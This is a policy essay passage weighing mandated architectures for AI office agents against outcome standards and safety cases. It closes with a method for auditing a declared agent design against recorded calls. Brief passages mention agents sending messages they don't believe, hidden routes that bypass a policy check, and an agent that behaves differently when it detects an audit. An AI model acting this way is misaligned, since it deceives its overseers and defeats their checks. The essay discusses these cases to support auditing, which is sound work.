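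FIPA's message language also set conditions that were hard to audit. To "inform" another agent of a fact, an agent had to believe the fact, intend the other agent to believe it too, and not already think that the other agent had a view on it. Michael Wooldridge pointed out in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998) that an outsider generally can't check whether a program meets conditions like these. An agent could send well-formed "inform" messages that it did not believe, and nobody reading the traffic could show that it had broken the standard. A rule that "the planner must decide the next step" could easily be just as hard to check.

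The US law on weapons comes closest to a compulsory architecture. In 2016 Congress required major weapons programmes starting after 2018 to use a *modular open system approach* as far as practicable. Major components must connect through defined interfaces so that the military can add, remove or replace them. The intended benefits are competition, cheaper upgrades and interoperability. Each programme chooses its own modules.

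The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 20 programmes in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025). Fourteen reported using the approach at least partly. Others cited the cost and time of the extra design work. Most of the 20 had left some key planning elements out of their documents, and officials said they had not formally analysed costs and benefits because policy did not explicitly require it. So eight years after Congress acted, a buyer with great leverage had achieved partial adoption and did not know whether the benefits justified the costs.

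None of these four efforts aimed at auditing, so their history is better evidence about adoption than about whether investigations improve. A powerful customer seems to have helped JAUS, and FIPA's experience suggests that leaving an agent's internal design open is not enough to win adoption. A regulator of office agents would have legal power over companies but would not buy their products, so it would have less influence over design details than the Army had.

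### What a mandate could offer auditors

A compulsory architecture would give auditors a common vocabulary. One company's "planner" may only list the steps of a task, while another's may also choose recipients and approve its own work, so an auditor has to learn what the term means in each system. But a regulator could also provide a common vocabulary by publishing definitions, much as NIST did for cloud computing. Developers could then describe their systems in those terms without having to follow a required design.

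The definitions would also make audits comparable. Suppose 50 companies report leaks of customer data. With shared parts, a regulator could discover that retrieval tools caused 30 of the leaks and focus on those tools. Counting leaked emails at each company's gateway would show which companies leaked the most, but not what their failures had in common. Standard parts have this advantage over boundary records only if investigators can identify the faulty part, and even the best methods still often can't do that for natural failures of language-model agents.

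The ability to reuse audit tools is a weaker argument for prescribing an agent's internal parts. If 30 agent designs each had their own log format, 10 audit tools would need 300 adapters to read them all. With a common format, each design and each tool would need one adapter, or 40 in all. But this saving comes from standardizing the log format, which doesn't depend on the agent's internal parts.

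Developers also have to design a system to record evidence from the start, because they can't recover approvals that last year's log never captured. A law that applies before deployment forces them to plan for this early. Here, too, a duty to keep specified records would secure most of the necessary evidence, but not all of it. If one program proposes an email, authorises it and writes the log, the auditor has only that program's record of its own actions. Requiring a separate program, with its own credentials, to authorise the email would give the auditor a second source. In this case a rule about the system's parts is justified, although the part it requires is conventional software outside the model.

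### Objections and replies

The most obvious danger of a mandate is that it would freeze designs while the technology is still changing. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 went out for comment in November 2025, 19 months before its planned publication. A standard list of agent parts written on that schedule would describe the agents of late 2025. Designs have changed in a similar way in cars, where some manufacturers replaced separate perception and planning software with jointly trained networks. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by putting a general duty in the law and the details in a standard that is easier to revise. The EU does this for logging. Companies may comply in another way if they can show that it works, but they lose the presumption of compliance, so they still have a reason to design to the standard.

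A mandate could also lead developers to comply only on paper. A developer might keep its single model and add a "planner" that writes a plausible plan, a "critic" that approves almost everything, and a diagram showing how they connect. The auditor would then have more documents but understand the system less well. Regulators can prevent this only by testing the running system. If they lack the access or staff to do that, they would probably do better not to require these components.

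Small firms would pay more relative to their revenue. A €100,000 assessment would take 10% of the revenue of a company with sales of €1 million, but 0.01% for one with sales of €1 billion. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that ACT, an association of app developers, was the only commenter to tell NIST directly that guidance written for the largest companies could lock out small developers. Supporters of a mandate could reply that a published architecture saves small firms design work, especially if someone supplies free compliant components. The EU also allows small companies to provide simplified technical documentation. Neither of these helps a small firm whose product is a new kind of agent that doesn't fit the architecture.

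A compulsory architecture would give an advantage to companies whose systems already follow it. Wallsten and Oh Lam think that capture by one firm is not a major issue now, because the commenters come from many layers of the industry and no layer is concentrated enough to determine the result. They worry more about the standards process, in which several identity companies want NIST to adopt their own approaches as the foundation. If NIST chose one, every other firm would have to build around it. An architecture that specified duties without naming products or protocols would limit this advantage, but it would make systems somewhat less compatible.

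Keeping the architecture voluntary would not remove these problems. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and expect government buyers and insurers to add it to their requirements. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part early, before NIST's agent standards influence procurement and supervision. NIST should therefore assume that companies may later find even voluntary guidance hard to refuse.

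### Outcome standards and safety cases

A regulator could avoid choosing the parts by setting an *outcome standard*, which specifies the result and leaves the design open. Under a rule that NHTSA issued in 2024, new cars must be able to stop without hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. A carmaker may use radar, cameras or a single neural network. Inspectors can drive a car at a target and see whether it stops.

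Outcomes are harder to test when harm is rare or difficult to recognise. Suppose a rule allows an office agent to disclose private data in no more than one email in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the agent meets it, a tester would need about 30,000 representative emails without a single disclosure, and someone would have to read them all. Investigators also couldn't use the result to find out why a later email leaked an address. An outcome standard therefore works better alongside record-keeping than as a replacement for it.

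UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case from the developer, as ISO 26262 does. It lists many hazards and topics to consider but doesn't prescribe an architecture. The UN's more recent work on automated driving also relies on a safety case, along with tests, monitoring after sale, and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. A developer can make its case from testing and external checks if its system is one end-to-end network, or use the separation between modules if it has ten.

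The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and challenge it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. More than 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" when the contractor handed the work over. A compulsory architecture can suffer from the same complacency, but a missing component is easier to notice than a weak argument in a safety case.

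The two approaches can be combined fairly easily. A developer would declare whatever architecture it uses and state which safety claims depend on it. If the bank said its income check never received an applicant's nationality, an auditor would know which separation to test. The bank would not have to test or defend boundaries that none of its claims relied on.

### Testing a declared architecture against the running system

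*Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) describes a method for comparing a design with the program that is supposed to follow it. An engineer draws the expected parts and connections, extracts the actual connections from the program, and assigns each piece of the program to a part. Software then labels each connection a *convergence* if it appears in both the drawing and the program, a *divergence* if it appears only in the program, or an *absence* if it appears only in the drawing. The original method worked on source code, but an auditor could apply it to an agent's recorded calls.

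The auditor might watch the office agent do 1,000 tasks, in each of which it tries to send one external email. The company has declared that every email passes through a policy check, which refers doubtful cases to a person.

| Connection | Declared? | Tasks in which it occurred | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner to policy check | Yes | 940 | Convergence |
| Policy check to mail tool | Yes | 910 | Convergence |
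| Planner to mail tool | No | 60 | Divergence |
| Policy check to human reviewer | Yes | 0 | Absence |

The 60 direct calls clearly breach the declared design. The auditor could detect them even if the company's own software mislabeled them, because the mail gateway would have sent 970 emails when the policy check had allowed only 910. The missing human reviewer is harder to interpret. Perhaps none of the 1,000 emails was doubtful, so the auditor should plant some doubtful ones and see whether they reach a person.

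The auditor has to sample enough tasks to catch occasional bypasses. If one task in 100 involves a bypass, the auditor needs 299 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If one in 1,000 does, the auditor needs 2,995. Someone who deliberately built a hidden route could make bypasses rarer still, so the auditor should also look for routes directly, for example by revoking the mail tool's credential in a test copy and then asking the agent to send email. If an email still gets out, the agent has another route.

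A system can have every declared connection and still leave the decision to one model. As a quick first check, the auditor can look at billing records from the model's provider. If the company declares a planner, a critic and a writer that each call the model, but the records show one call per task, the three "parts" are probably headings in a single reply. If the calls are separate, the auditor can edit the plan and rerun the writer, as in the case of the leaked address. Repeating this across many tasks shows how often the writer follows the planner. The auditor can also test the policy check by sending it 100 requests that the rules forbid and counting how many it allows.

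The test copy must also match the product customers use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and changed how the engine ran. An agent might also behave differently if it can tell it is being audited. The auditor should therefore take most of the sample from ordinary work, confirm that the tested version is the deployed one, and repeat the tests after significant updates. Few outside auditors can get the access this requires without a contract or a legal power.

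Some duties are much easier to test than others. An auditor could get a yes-or-no answer on whether only the authorising program holds the mail credential by checking the access settings and trying to send a few emails. How far the planner does the planning is a matter of degree, so a regulator who made that duty compulsory would have to decide how often the writer may depart from the plan before the company is breaking the law.
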